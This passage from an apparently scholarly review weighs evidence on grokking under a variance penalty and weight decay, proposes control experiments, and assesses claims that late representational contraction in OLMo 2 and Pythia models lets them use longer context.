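Other results also point to a more general effect. On addition, fully connected networks grokked after about 7,000 steps on average whether the penalty spared 16 or 64 of the 128 directions. Kazanskii suggests that suppressing surplus directions matters more than the exact number spared, but general regularisation could produce the same pattern. Without the penalty, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 cut the average time to grokking on addition from 362,000 to 27,000 steps.

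The penalty can also prevent grokking. Transformers with 64 or 128 units grokked on addition in all ten runs without it, but in only three of ten with it. The penalized runs kept the target of four directions that had worked for 32 units, so a target that grows with width might do better.

Two further controls would test whether dimension is the cause. One would penalise variance equally in all directions, reducing total variance by as much as the original penalty does. If this accelerated grokking as much, the number of directions would not explain the effect. The other would divide the penalised variance by the total variance, so that the penalty depends only on the shape of the spectrum. A large speed-up from this version would be much stronger evidence for dimension. Recording the size of the weights and the within-class variance would also help, because weight decay and clustering by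 class are both plausible explanations. Such controls matter because a penalty can work for reasons other than the proposed one, as in the previous section, where a version of the Fisher penalty with random labels worked just as well.

### A verdict on the late contraction

One claim is that language models contract their representations late in pretraining, and that this contraction lets them use longer context. The contraction is well supported for OLMo 2 7B, where effective rank and soft entropy both indicate it, although the evidence comes from one training run. It is less certain for OLMo 2 1B and Pythia-6.9B.

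The link to longer context has much weaker support. In Pythia-6.9B, context-dependent features appear gradually over most of training, with no known break at the start of the contraction. Li and colleagues did not test whether effective rank predicts the use of context better than the loss, and they did not intervene on effective rank. The evidence supports the narrower claim that effective rank falls after an earlier expansion and that, in Pythia models, most of the improvement on TriviaQA comes during that fall.

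One could test the causal claim by pretraining small language models with and without a penalty that keeps the effective rank from falling, then comparing how much lower each model's loss is for tokens late in a text than for tokens near its start. If the penalty prevents the contraction but this advantage grows as much as it does without the penalty, the models don't need the contraction to use longer context.
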